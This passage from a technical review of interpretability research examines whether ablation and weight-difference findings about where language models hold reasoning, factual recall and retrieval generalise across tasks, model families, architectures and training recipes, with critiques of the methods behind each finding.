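Song and colleagues compared tasks in the same way. The table gives the largest fall in accuracy from removing a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Scoring | Largest fall | Sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value retrieval (find the value stored with a key) | likelihood | 0.8 | first few |
| HellaSwag (choose a plausible continuation) | likelihood | 0.3 | early |
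| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | likelihood | 0.06 | early and some middle |
| GSM8K (written solutions) | generated answer | 0.6 or more | early and middle |

A second likelihood measure showed larger drops for HellaSwag (0.5) and MathQA (0.08) in the same places. In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 sharply reduced GSM8K accuracy, by more than 0.5 in the worst cases. Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval and knowledge sit in shallow layers and that reasoning relies on deeper ones.

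GSM8K is the only one of the four tasks with generated answers, so its broader pattern could come from the scoring. MathQA also tests mathematics, but its largest drop differs tenfold from GSM8K's. MathQA questions have five options, so a model that guesses still scores 0.2, and one that starts not far above that can't drop much. The results also don't show a double dissociation, because removing some middle layers harms GSM8K but not retrieval, while no layer's removal harms retrieval but not GSM8K. Removing the earliest layers harms every task.

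Other experiments help to separate the effect of the task from the effect of how it is scored. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers that ruined GSM8K performance and found that summarisation, which also requires the model to write its answer, stayed largely stable. The model still failed at sums whose answers needed only one token. So whether a task needs the middle layers doesn't depend only on how much text the model must generate. Similarly, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) found that MMLU results survived the removal of deep layers even when the model wrote out its reasoning first, while GSM8K results got worse immediately.

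In that study, HellaSwag scores also fell as soon as deep layers were removed, which conflicts with Song and colleagues' result. The study removed deep layers in groups, while Song and colleagues removed one at a time. Neighbouring layers may compensate for a single missing layer but not for several. If so, the finding that HellaSwag depends on early layers partly reflects how many layers were removed at once.

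Song and colleagues also tried to narrow reasoning down to single heads. Disabling certain heads in layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, the last layer, lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 0.6. Only the final scoring of tokens comes after that layer, so these heads might support the reasoning, or the model might need them just to write an answer properly. In the distilled Llama model, the largest drops from disabling a head in each of the three layers tested were only 0.03, 0.015 and 0.008. The two smaller drops could easily be noise, because accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems has a standard error of about 0.01 and picking the largest drop among 32 heads exaggerates the effect.

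Where ablation locates a capability depends on the task and the metric, so a claim about location is incomplete unless it names both. Shao and Wu tested the model on ordinary conversation and judged it by whether its text made sense, so a model that could no longer add might have received the same grade.

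## Do the locations hold in other architectures and model families?

Removing layer 23 of Qwen3-8B seriously damages its mathematical ability. To check this in Llama-3.1-8B, researchers first have to decide which layer to remove. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and Llama has 32, so the match could be layer 23, layer 20 (the same relative depth), or whichever layer serves the same function.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which parts of two models can correspond:

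- **Functional:** they do the same job, wherever they are.
- **Developmental:** they emerge at the same point in training.
- **Positional:** they occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other parts in the same way, for instance by always following a certain kind of head.
- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions of weight space.

Trott treats the functional match as the minimum and the others as additional evidence. Shao and Wu's hypothesis about o_proj specifies a function and a rough position (a type of matrix, but no layer).

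### When only the seed changes

The easiest case for any of these matches is two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Pythia, a suite of open models trained on the same data, includes nine such runs for each of several sizes. Trott used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and looked for heads that attend to the previous token. In a text of $n$ tokens, a head's score is its average attention from each token to the one before:

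$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} a_{i,\,i-1}$$

In models of every size, strong previous-token heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. The training step alone explained 95% of the variation in the top head's score across all sizes and seeds. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their best heads scored higher.

The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and their relative depth matched poorly across model sizes. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not how the model uses the result. Still, if changing only the seed can move a location, a layer number found in one published model might not hold even for a second run of the same model.

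Attention heads in two models can also seem to do the same job until the test sentences change. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), Rivière and Trott searched two Pythia models for heads that help to settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". They found candidates in both. They then changed the sentences, for example by putting "kind of" between the two words. The heads in the 14-million-parameter model worked poorly after such changes, while several in the 410-million-parameter model kept attending to the right word.

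### Factual recall in 17 models

When a GPT-style model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", early MLP layers appear to do most of the recall, at the last token of the name. Many researchers have accepted this claim about where models recall facts. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested it in 17 models: five GPT models, three Llama models, five Qwen2.5 models and four of DeepSeek's distilled models. They ran three tests on each model, using 100 facts that it completed correctly.

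1. **Restoration.** They added noise to the vectors of the subject's name, which lowers the probability of the right answer $o$. Then they restored one module's original output at one layer and measured how much of the probability came back:

$$\text{effect} = P(o \mid \text{noise, one output restored}) - P(o \mid \text{noise})$$

2. **Severing.** They started from a restored state but kept one module's output at its noisy value. If the restoration then has less effect, the information was passing through that module.
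3. **Knockout.** They set a module's output to zero in five neighbouring layers. They then looked at the model's top 50 tokens and counted how many were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject.

In the GPT and Llama models, restoration had its largest effects in early MLP layers, as the earlier work predicts. In the Qwen models, early attention layers also had notably large effects. Severing gave different results. The table shows how much of the effect disappeared after severing the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated.

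| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, Qwen looks almost the same as Llama, and GPT-2 XL relies most on attention. Choe and colleagues argue that severing is too weak a test of attention, because information can take another route around a blocked layer. The knockout blocks more of these routes, and its results matched those of the restoration test. Zeroing early attention layers sharply lowered the score in most Qwen models.

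Their explanation is plausible, because restoring and blocking can disagree whenever a model has a backup route, as with the transplants discussed earlier. But the knockout also affected five layers at once, used zeros instead of noisy values, and measured whether the top tokens were related to the subject, not whether the model got the fact right. So it isn't clear which change made the results agree.

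Another possible explanation is that attention was only assembling the name. "Angela Merkel" takes up several tokens, and a model has to combine them before it can look anything up. Choe and colleagues checked this by repeating the restoration test with 100 single-token subjects, and the difference between the models remained.

Some models were exceptions within their families. Early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large, and Llama-3.2-3B depended on it in the knockout test, although the restoration test showed no clear attention effect in that model. The MLPs contributed in Qwen models too. The results therefore support the claim that early attention matters more in most Qwen models than in most GPT and Llama models, but not the claim that Qwen models store facts in attention instead of the MLPs.

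All three tests change activations, not weights. Activation-based diagnostics evidently have the same trouble generalising as weight-space ones. A pattern that held across GPT models became a claim about language models in general, but then it didn't fit a popular new family well.

### Is the difference due to architecture?

Choe and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture lead to different recall mechanisms. However, Llama and Qwen2.5 have very similar architectures. Both use the block described earlier, with RMSNorm, a gated MLP, and key and value heads that several query heads share. GPT-2 has an older kind of normalisation, an MLP without a gate, and no shared heads. If these features decided where recall happens, Llama and Qwen should agree and GPT-2 should differ. Instead, GPT-2 and Llama mostly agree, and Qwen differs from both.

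An appendix to the paper looks for a design feature that could explain the split and doesn't find one:

- **Attention heads.** Counted over all layers, the Qwen models in the comparison have 336 and 1,920 heads. Llama and GPT-2 XL fall in between, with 512 to 1,200.
- **MLP width.** Llama-3.1-8B has a wider MLP than Qwen2.5-14B (14,336 against 13,824), but Llama-3.2-1B has a narrower one than Qwen2.5-1.5B (8,192 against 8,960).
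- **Vocabulary.** Llama's 128,256 tokens are much closer to Qwen's 151,936 than to GPT-2's 50,257, yet Llama behaves like GPT-2.

A combination of architectural features could still be responsible, or a single feature that the appendix leaves out. Qwen2.5, for example, adds bias vectors to its queries, keys and values, and Llama doesn't. But the families also differ in their training data, which Choe and colleagues did not compare, so we can't tell from these models whether architecture or data is responsible. Separating the two would require models of one design trained on different data, and models of different designs trained on the same data, with several seeds of each.

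Three of the "DeepSeek" models are fine-tuned Qwen models and one is a fine-tuned Llama, so they don't add a fourth family. They mostly behave like the models they came from, though the 7B one gave inconsistent results. One developer distilled all four, yet factual recall was in different places depending on the base model, so the cause of the difference was probably there before fine-tuning. But each base model has both its own design and its own training data, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects either.

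Shao and Wu's evidence for o_proj includes weight differences from six model pairs, covering both Qwen and Llama, but they ran all their reported transplants, selective training and ablations on Qwen models. If Qwen relies unusually heavily on attention, changing o_proj may have larger effects there than in Llama. Findings about factual recall may not apply to reasoning, so this is only a reason to repeat the interventions in another family. Qwen and Llama also differ in which heads emerge during reasoning training (see training recipes, below).

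### Mechanisms that recur

Some findings carry over. The best example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later says "Ada", the head attends to what followed the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely. Trott cites Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found such heads at similar relative depths in models of various sizes. The heads also develop similarly during training and all rely on a previous-token head, so they match on four of the five axes. Trott also cites Tigges and colleagues (2024), who tracked several circuits through training in Pythia models and found fairly similar timing across sizes.

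Trott suggests that these heads are good candidates for generalisation because their function is defined in terms of tokens, not human concepts, and directly helps predict the next token. Any model trained on text benefits from learning it. "Reasoning" is a human label for many different operations, so there is much less reason to expect it to be in the same module in every model.

Factual recall also looks more uniform across models when described more coarsely. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 2,000 facts each. They let only some layers process the subject's name and gave the other layers activations from a different subject. They then searched for a set of layers that was enough to produce the right answer, but no longer enough if any one layer was removed.

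| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer needed | 4.6 of 32 | 8.0 of 36 |
| Facts whose path skips at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a second path | 80% | 83% |
| Average last layer of the second path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

In both models, recall usually finishes in early to middle layers, takes several steps and has backup paths, but the depth and the choice of layers differ between the two. Hochman and colleagues tested whole layers, so their results can't show whether attention or the MLP matters more. They also don't know whether a model uses the backup paths when nobody intervenes.

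Even a location that recurs across language models may go unused after further training. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two sites for factual recall in every language model tested, one in early layers at the subject's name and one in later layers at the end of the prompt. It also examines LLaVA-style models, which are language models trained further to accept images. The early site was inactive in these models, although the underlying language model has it.

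*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* compares the activations of related models on the same inputs, channel by channel. In both Qwen2.5 and Llama-2 pairs, a small share of channels had by far the largest differences. These channels were spread over the whole network, with no layer or module dominating, which doesn't fit well with a special role for o_proj. However, the paper measures absolute differences, so channels that always have large activations would tend to rank highest in any pair, whatever the models had learned.

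The finding that a few channels differ most held in both model families, but the finer claim that different abilities use different channels held less well in Llama-2. The paper measures how much the top 1% of channels for each ability overlap. English mathematics and English science shared 68% of these channels in the Qwen2.5-7B pair, but 82% to 89% in the three Llama-2 pairs. The paper suggests that in Llama-2 more of the top channels lie in parts that every task uses, such as the output head.

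### Experts instead of one MLP

Both models in each of these comparisons have the same kinds of parts, but many recent models have different ones. In the mixture-of-experts models GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly every layer has 128 small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks 8 of them for each token. The experts hold about 95% of the weights, according to Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*. Saying that a capability is in the MLPs of such a model therefore rules out very little.

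A single expert is a more useful unit, but it has no obvious match in a dense model (one without experts), and expert 57 in one model needn't resemble expert 57 in another. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore looked for relevant experts without relying on position. They asked both models the same factual questions in many languages and compared the routing for right and wrong answers. When they switched off the roughly 20 experts that stood out, out of about 6,000, the model failed on over 40% of the questions it had answered correctly. That is a large effect for 0.3% of the experts, but the method only works for facts that the model already gets wrong in some languages, and those facts may be weakly stored. The model also still answered more than half of the questions correctly, which Bandarkar and colleagues take as a sign that knowledge in these models is redundant and widely dispersed.

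Other studies find that methods or results from dense models don't carry over directly to mixture-of-experts models. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) argues that the usual attribution methods miss the interaction between shared experts, which process every token, and the experts the router selects. The shared experts seem to handle basic steps, such as identifying the entity, while the routed experts add specifics, such as linking Canada to Ottawa. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, not in broad subjects or single tokens.

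Attention heads may also matter more in some architectures than in others. In *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026), masking the ten most important attention heads lowered a factual recall score by less than 10% in a mixture-of-experts model and by more than 50% in a dense one. The paper attributes the difference to the first model's sparse design. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one between Llama and Qwen, because the models' training also differed: the mixture-of-experts model was trained on about 5 trillion tokens and the dense one on 2.5 trillion.

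### Recurrent layers instead of attention

Hybrid models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones. Attention keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, while a recurrent layer compresses the sequence so far into a fixed-size memory. Researchers have mostly studied how these models retrieve information from the prompt.

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025), Michalak and Abreu disabled all attention heads in two RecurrentGemma models and in Jamba, and retrieval fell to zero. Keeping about 15% of the heads was enough for nearly perfect retrieval. They conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues found a double dissociation in Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1. With only the stored keys and values from a context, the models kept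 64% to 98% of their retrieval accuracy but almost never answered in the right language. With only the recurrent memory, they failed completely at retrieval but answered in the right language 70% to 80% of the time.

Michalak and Abreu's "exclusively" turned out to be too strong for hybrids in general. In *The Key Handoff* (2026), Kale, Baser and Vishwanath gave models short stories and asked where an object was. In one example, a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. In all twelve models they studied, dense and hybrid, an attention layer turned "Alice" into a place. But some hybrids have recurrent layers after their last attention layer. Replacing the memory of those layers with memory from a story where Alice is in the kitchen raised the odds of "kitchen" in four of seven hybrids, by a factor of up to 2.7, though normally not enough to change the model's first choice. A test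 that only counts correct answers would miss an effect of this size. RecurrentGemma-9B lacks the kind of memory that allows such a lookup, so Michalak and Abreu's conclusion may well be right for that model.

The type of architecture doesn't determine whether a hybrid model retrieves from its recurrent memory. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 does, but the larger model from which NVIDIA pruned and distilled it does not, even though both have the same kinds of layers.

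Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that recurrent layers also contribute to retrieval before attention does the lookup. In Qwen3.5, a block of three recurrent layers identifies which item the question is about, and the next attention layer builds its query from the result. They call this the Address block, and it has no direct counterpart in earlier accounts of retrieval. They tested it by zeroing the output of its recurrent layers, and by replacing that output with the output from a prompt with a different question to see whether the model would answer that question instead. The two largest models have several such blocks, so they zeroed or replaced the outputs of those blocks together.

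| Qwen3.5 model | Accuracy without the Address block(s) | Share of answers redirected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The second test shows that these layers steer retrieval in both the smallest model and the 27B one, but the larger model can retrieve by other means when they are removed. Ablation alone would therefore make the layers look essential in the smallest model and irrelevant in the 27B one. An ablation result can fail to generalise within one model family even when the mechanism does.

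The mechanism also carried over between families. IBM's Granite 4.0 models use a different kind of recurrent layer from Qwen's, but they also have Address blocks. Zeng and colleagues put Qwen's block into Granite, using fitted linear maps to translate between the models' vectors. In the small pair, Granite's accuracy was 0.92 with Qwen's block and 0.01 with no block, and the reverse swap also worked. In the larger pair, Qwen's block again worked in Granite (0.94), but Granite's two blocks brought Qwen only to 0.46, compared with 0.35 with no block and 0.75 with its own. These swaps were possible because the researchers matched blocks by what they do and by the attention layer they feed, since neither layer numbers nor matrix names line up between the families.

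Matching matrices by name would undermine a test of the o_proj hypothesis in such a model. Qwen3.5's recurrent layers also end in a matrix that maps their result back into the residual stream, so it looks like the counterpart of o_proj. But during retrieval, that matrix in the Address block carries information about what to retrieve, while o_proj in the attention layer carries the retrieved information. A researcher who transplanted or trained both together as "the output projection" would be treating matrices with different functions as the same component.

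## Do the locations hold under a different training recipe?

The six weight differences that Shao and Wu measured all come from one training recipe, DeepSeek's distillation. Many other models learned to reason through reinforcement learning instead. If the ability to reason sits in o_proj, then o_proj should stand out in those models too.

### Reinforcement learning leaves most weights alone

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning. Across ten models and seven algorithms, 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, 86% of the weights stayed the same.

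Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, except the normalisation weights, which hardly changed. This is a count of changed weights, not a measure of how far they moved, so o_proj could still have had the largest norm. But the count gives no sign that reinforcement learning concentrates changes in one module.

Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the training, updating only the weights that had changed in the full run. The resulting models did about as well as the fully trained ones or better, and every weight ended up within 0.0001 of its value after full training. This is less surprising than it sounds, because they chose which weights to update by looking at the end of the full run, so the weights they froze would have ended up where they started anyway. In the small models described earlier, training randomly chosen weights was enough too.

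A further comparison suggests that something other than the training method causes the difference in sparsity between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

| Training method | Text the model learned from | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | its own correct answers | 91.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | text unlike its own | 6.8% |
| Preference training (DPO) | text close to its own | 81.4% |
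| Preference training (DPO) | text unlike its own | 6.8% and 7.7% |

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, is an offline method that trains a model to make the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse one. With either method, the number of changed weights depended on how close the training text was to what the model would have written itself. The rows involve different models, so the comparison isn't fully controlled, but the gaps are very large. Shao and Wu's pairs belong with the dense cases, since R1's long solutions are very unlike what the base models write.

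### How rounding hides small changes

A weight that appears unchanged may still have moved during training, because most published models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, and is $2^{e-7}$ for a weight between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$. If training moves a weight by less than half the gap, the stored value stays the same.

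The next table shows how much this matters at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which several of the reinforcement learning experiments in this section used. It assumes the optimiser moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, always in the same direction.

| Weight | Gap to the next bfloat16 value | Steps before the stored value changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 61 |
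| 0.2 | 0.00098 | 488 |

Two weights can therefore receive identical training while only the smaller one appears to change. Normalisation weights are often around 1, and the gap between representable values just above 1 is 0.0078, so rounding may be why these weights seemed to stay fixed.

Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* objects that a fixed tolerance doesn't suit bfloat16, because the gap between neighbouring values varies with their size. For weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude, the gap is smaller than the tolerance, so the method can miss real changes in stored values, but it never counts an unchanged weight as changed. The paper instead uses a relative tolerance of 0.1%, which is narrower than any gap and so treats two weights as equal only if their stored values are identical.

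| Starting model | Training method | Data | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | supervised (DeepSeek's distillation) | mixed | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | reinforcement learning | mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | reinforcement learning | code | 45.5% and 52.5% |
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | reinforcement learning | mixed | 38.4% and 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | supervised | mathematics and code | 0.6% |
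| Qwen3-8B-Base | reinforcement learning | mathematics | 79.9% and 79.7% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | supervised | mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | reinforcement learning | mathematics | 68.3% |

Across the models in this comparison, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. The contrast remains, but the lowest figure for reinforcement learning is now about half what it was. None of these models is in Mukherjee and colleagues' list, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the better test and how much from the choice of models.

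The first row is the distillation used in the smallest of Shao and Wu's six pairs. Nearly every weight in that model changed, so rounding probably had little effect on its norms. Rounding could distort the same measurement in a pair trained with reinforcement learning, where a module with large weights would lose more of its small changes.

Many of the "unchanged" weights had probably received updates. When the researchers raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), who found that the sparsity mostly disappears with 32-bit storage. Learning rates may also explain part of the contrast between recipes. In one study discussed below, the supervised learning rate was 40 times the main rate for reinforcement learning. A rate that much higher would cut the 61 steps in the table above to two.

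### Five runs that changed the same weights

*The Path Not Taken* then examines where the visible changes are in the five reinforcement learning runs that start from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. One run was trained on mathematics, two on code, and two on a mixture that also included science and logic puzzles. Four used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each answer against other answers to the same problem, and one used a related algorithm.

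For two runs with sets of changed weights $A$ and $B$, they measured the overlap as the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

The second formula gives the expected overlap if both runs change a share $p$ of the weights at random. These are the averages over all pairs of runs for the 13th block:

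| Module | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| q_proj | 0.580 | 0.430 |
| k_proj | 0.580 | 0.413 |
| v_proj | 0.597 | 0.467 |
| o_proj | 0.552 | 0.373 |
| gate_proj | 0.575 | 0.437 |
| up_proj | 0.578 | 0.443 |
| down_proj | 0.585 | 0.453 |

Assuming the runs changed similar shares of o_proj, about 71% of the o_proj weights that changed in one run also changed in another, compared with 54% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues found above-chance overlap in other models too. With two random seeds, 60.5% of one run's changed weights also changed in the other (36.7% by chance). When the seed, dataset and algorithm all differed, the overlap was 59.1% of one run's changed weights (23.0% by chance) and 33.2% of the other's (12.9% by chance).

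The chance column depends only on how many weights changed, so we can use it to estimate each module's share of changed weights. In this block, about 54% of the weights in o_proj changed visibly, the smallest share of any module, compared with 58% to 64% in the other six. This is only one block of one small model, and a module with fewer changed weights can still have the largest norm. Still, this model had a different kind of reasoning training, and o_proj doesn't stand out as the distilled pairs would suggest.

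The same location recurs in five runs, but this may not be a robust finding about how models learn to reason. Some of the runs taught mathematics and others taught code, and the overlap appears in all seven modules. The runs also share a base model and a number format, and either could be responsible for the overlap.

Rounding can produce an overlap like this even if training has no preference for any weight. Suppose that half of a matrix's weights are small and half are large, and that each run moves all of them at random. Because of rounding, a small weight visibly changes with a probability of 85% and a large one with a probability of 23%. Overall, 54% of the weights change, as in o_proj. The expected overlap between two such runs is

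$$J = \frac{\tfrac12(0.85^2 + 0.23^2)}{2 \times 0.54 - \tfrac12(0.85^2 + 0.23^2)} \approx 0.56$$

which is close to the measured 0.552. The two probabilities are convenient choices, so the example shows only that rounding could explain the overlap, not that it does. The chance level in the paper can't rule this out because it treats all the weights in a matrix alike.

There is better evidence that training tends to change weights in some places more than others. The changed weights form stripes along rows of the query, key and value matrices and along columns of o_proj. These stripes appear early in training and stay in place as more weights change. They also appear in Llama and Mistral models. Random movement would produce stripes only if small weights were arranged in stripes.

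### Rotating the base model

*The Path Not Taken* explains the recurring locations in three steps, which it calls gates:

1. **A limit on each update.** Each step of online reinforcement learning changes the model's output probabilities only slightly. If $K$ is the size of that change (the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions), then roughly $\|\Delta W\| \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$, where $\mu$ is a lower bound on how sharply the outputs respond to a change in the weights.
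2. **The geometry of the base model.** Pretraining gives each matrix a few dominant directions, and the outputs are very sensitive to changes there. A small update therefore tends to go elsewhere.
3. **Precision.** Rounding to bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, which makes the pattern look sharper than it is.

The formula in the first step limits the size of an update but doesn't determine its direction, so the second step depends on measurements. Reinforcement learning hardly rotated the matrices' dominant directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. The weights that changed were also less likely than chance to be main contributors to those directions, and more likely than chance to be small. Rounding alone would produce the overlap with small weights, but the small rotations do support the account.

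Mukherjee and colleagues found that removing the explicit penalty on KL divergence barely affected the share of unchanged weights (68.8% without it and 69.8% with it). This seems to conflict with the first step of this account, but the limit in that step doesn't depend on the penalty, since training a model on its own answers in small, clipped steps already imposes one. Both papers therefore attribute the small updates to much the same cause.

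To test whether the base model's geometry is responsible, the researchers altered it in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's function. They used a version of the change described earlier, multiplying the value matrix by a rotation $R$ and undoing the rotation in o_proj. In one of the two layers, they also reordered the heads. They then ran the same reinforcement learning. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in all the others.

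They call this strong causal evidence that the base model's geometry steers the updates. That goes too far, because of how they counted the overlap. Rotating the base model also rotates the updates. Under plain gradient descent, the change in o_proj becomes

$$\Delta W_O' = \Delta W_O\,R^{\top}$$

Suppose training would have changed one weight by 0.10 and left its neighbour unchanged. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same training changes both by about 0.07. The model learns the same thing, but the list of changed weights is different, so an overlap counted by position would drop even if the geometry had no influence. Adam adjusts each weight separately, so its updates would differ somewhat more. Rotating the trained weights back before counting could separate the two explanations, but the paper describes no such step.

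Either way, the recurring locations depend on how the base model's weights are written down, which doesn't affect what the model can do. A location that is stable across runs can therefore reflect the base model and the number format rather than the skill. The problem is milder for claims about whole modules, because a rotation preserves the total size of a module's change, though the rescalings described earlier do not.

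### Which attention heads appear

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared training recipes by looking at attention heads instead of weights. They estimated how much each connection between heads and MLPs contributes to a model's output and kept the strongest connections. They called a head emergent if it was in the resulting network after training but not before. Most of their experiments used small Qwen2.5-Math models.

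- **Distillation.** DeepSeek's distilled models had many emergent heads, mostly in early and middle layers. About two thirds of the original heads were still active.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** Their own training on reasoning text also produced many emergent heads, but mostly in middle and late layers. About half appeared within 100 steps, and most remained until the end.
- **GRPO.** Few heads emerged, and they came and went as the reward rose and fell. The final set was small and had limited overlap with the heads from supervised fine-tuning.

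The supervised fine-tuning run was meant to approximate distillation, which is the same kind of training, but its heads emerged in different layers. The pattern changed again in Llama-3.2-1B, where heads from supervised fine-tuning were spread over early and middle layers and GRPO activated many more heads than it had in Qwen. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama started out weaker at mathematics and had more to learn.

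The researchers disabled five to ten heads at a time in the distilled models to test whether the emergent heads matter. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2024 and on AMC, an easier competition.

| Heads disabled | AIME, 1.5B | AMC, 1.5B | AIME, 7B | AMC, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads found only before distillation | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
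| Heads used for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

These results are erratic. In the 1.5B model, disabling the emergent heads lowered the AIME score by one problem out of 30, while disabling the older heads did more damage on AMC. Disabling the trivia heads destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics. In the 7B model, all three interventions raised the AIME score. The rise from 40.0 to 53.3 is four problems and could easily be chance, but it is not evidence that the model needs those heads.

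The results also depend on how the heads are disabled. The table comes from setting their output to zero. When Park and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average in a pilot test on the 1.5B model, disabling either the emergent or the older heads lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50. The clearest result comes from their own supervised run, where disabling about ten emergent heads sharply lowered scores on every benchmark, often to near zero. But such a broad drop could mean that the heads do something more basic than reasoning.

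Another problem is that the study identified the heads by contrasting typical openings from the two kinds of model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the molecular". A head that responds to the style of an opening would score highly on this test even if it had no part in solving the problem. The study is therefore good evidence that the method gives different locations for different recipes, but weaker evidence that the location of reasoning itself changes.

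### The same data with different losses

Comparisons between published models mix differences in data, base model and training method. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, removed most of these. They trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with six different losses (the quantities that training minimises) on answers from the same stronger model to the same mathematics problems. They trained only adapters on the four attention matrices, then compared the directions of the weight differences:

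$$\cos(\Delta W, \Delta W') = \frac{\langle \Delta W, \Delta W' \rangle}{\|\Delta W\|\,\|\Delta W'\|}$$

A value of 1 means that two weight differences point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Loss | Cosine with ordinary supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Supervised, correct answers only (RFT) | 0.98 |
| Supervised, weighted by reward (RIFT) | 0.97 |
| Offline GRPO | about 0.74 |
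| Supervised, each token weighted by the model's own probability for it (DFT) | 0.57 |
| DPO | about 0.06 |

They later added online GRPO, in which the model learned from its own answers. The cosine between online GRPO and supervised fine-tuning was only 0.025. Offline GRPO had used the same fixed answers as the other offline losses, so much of their agreement seems to come from the shared text. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the source of the text matters more than the name of the method. The DPO result is harder to interpret because that run used a learning rate ten times smaller and about a fortieth as many examples. With the same loss, changing only the learning rate by a factor of ten lowered the cosine to about 0.55.

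The random seed made an even bigger difference. The weight differences from two supervised runs that differed only in their seeds had a cosine of 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate, far below the 0.98 between two different losses with the same seed. This is because the matrix $A$ in the adapter $\Delta W = BA$ starts with random values and determines which input directions the adapter responds to, so a new seed gives a new set of directions. The two runs still reached much the same solution. Their main output directions were almost identical, and a half-and-half blend of the two adapters had nearly the same error as either one.

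Agreement between weight differences also doesn't mean that they improve the model's reasoning. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 94.0% of GSM8K problems. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 87.6%, while DPO (94.2%) and online GRPO (93.7%) barely changed it. Three losses moved the weights in closely similar directions, but this made the model worse at this test. Since the adapters covered only attention, the experiment can't show whether these losses would have favoured attention or the MLP.

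Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, looked at full weight differences in 14 comparisons between base models and versions tuned to follow instructions or preferences. They asked whether the changes concentrate in a few important directions. For a matrix that reads from the residual stream, they took the 50 directions along which its input varies most and computed

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\|\Delta W\,\Pi\|^2 / \|\Delta W\|^2}{50/d}$$

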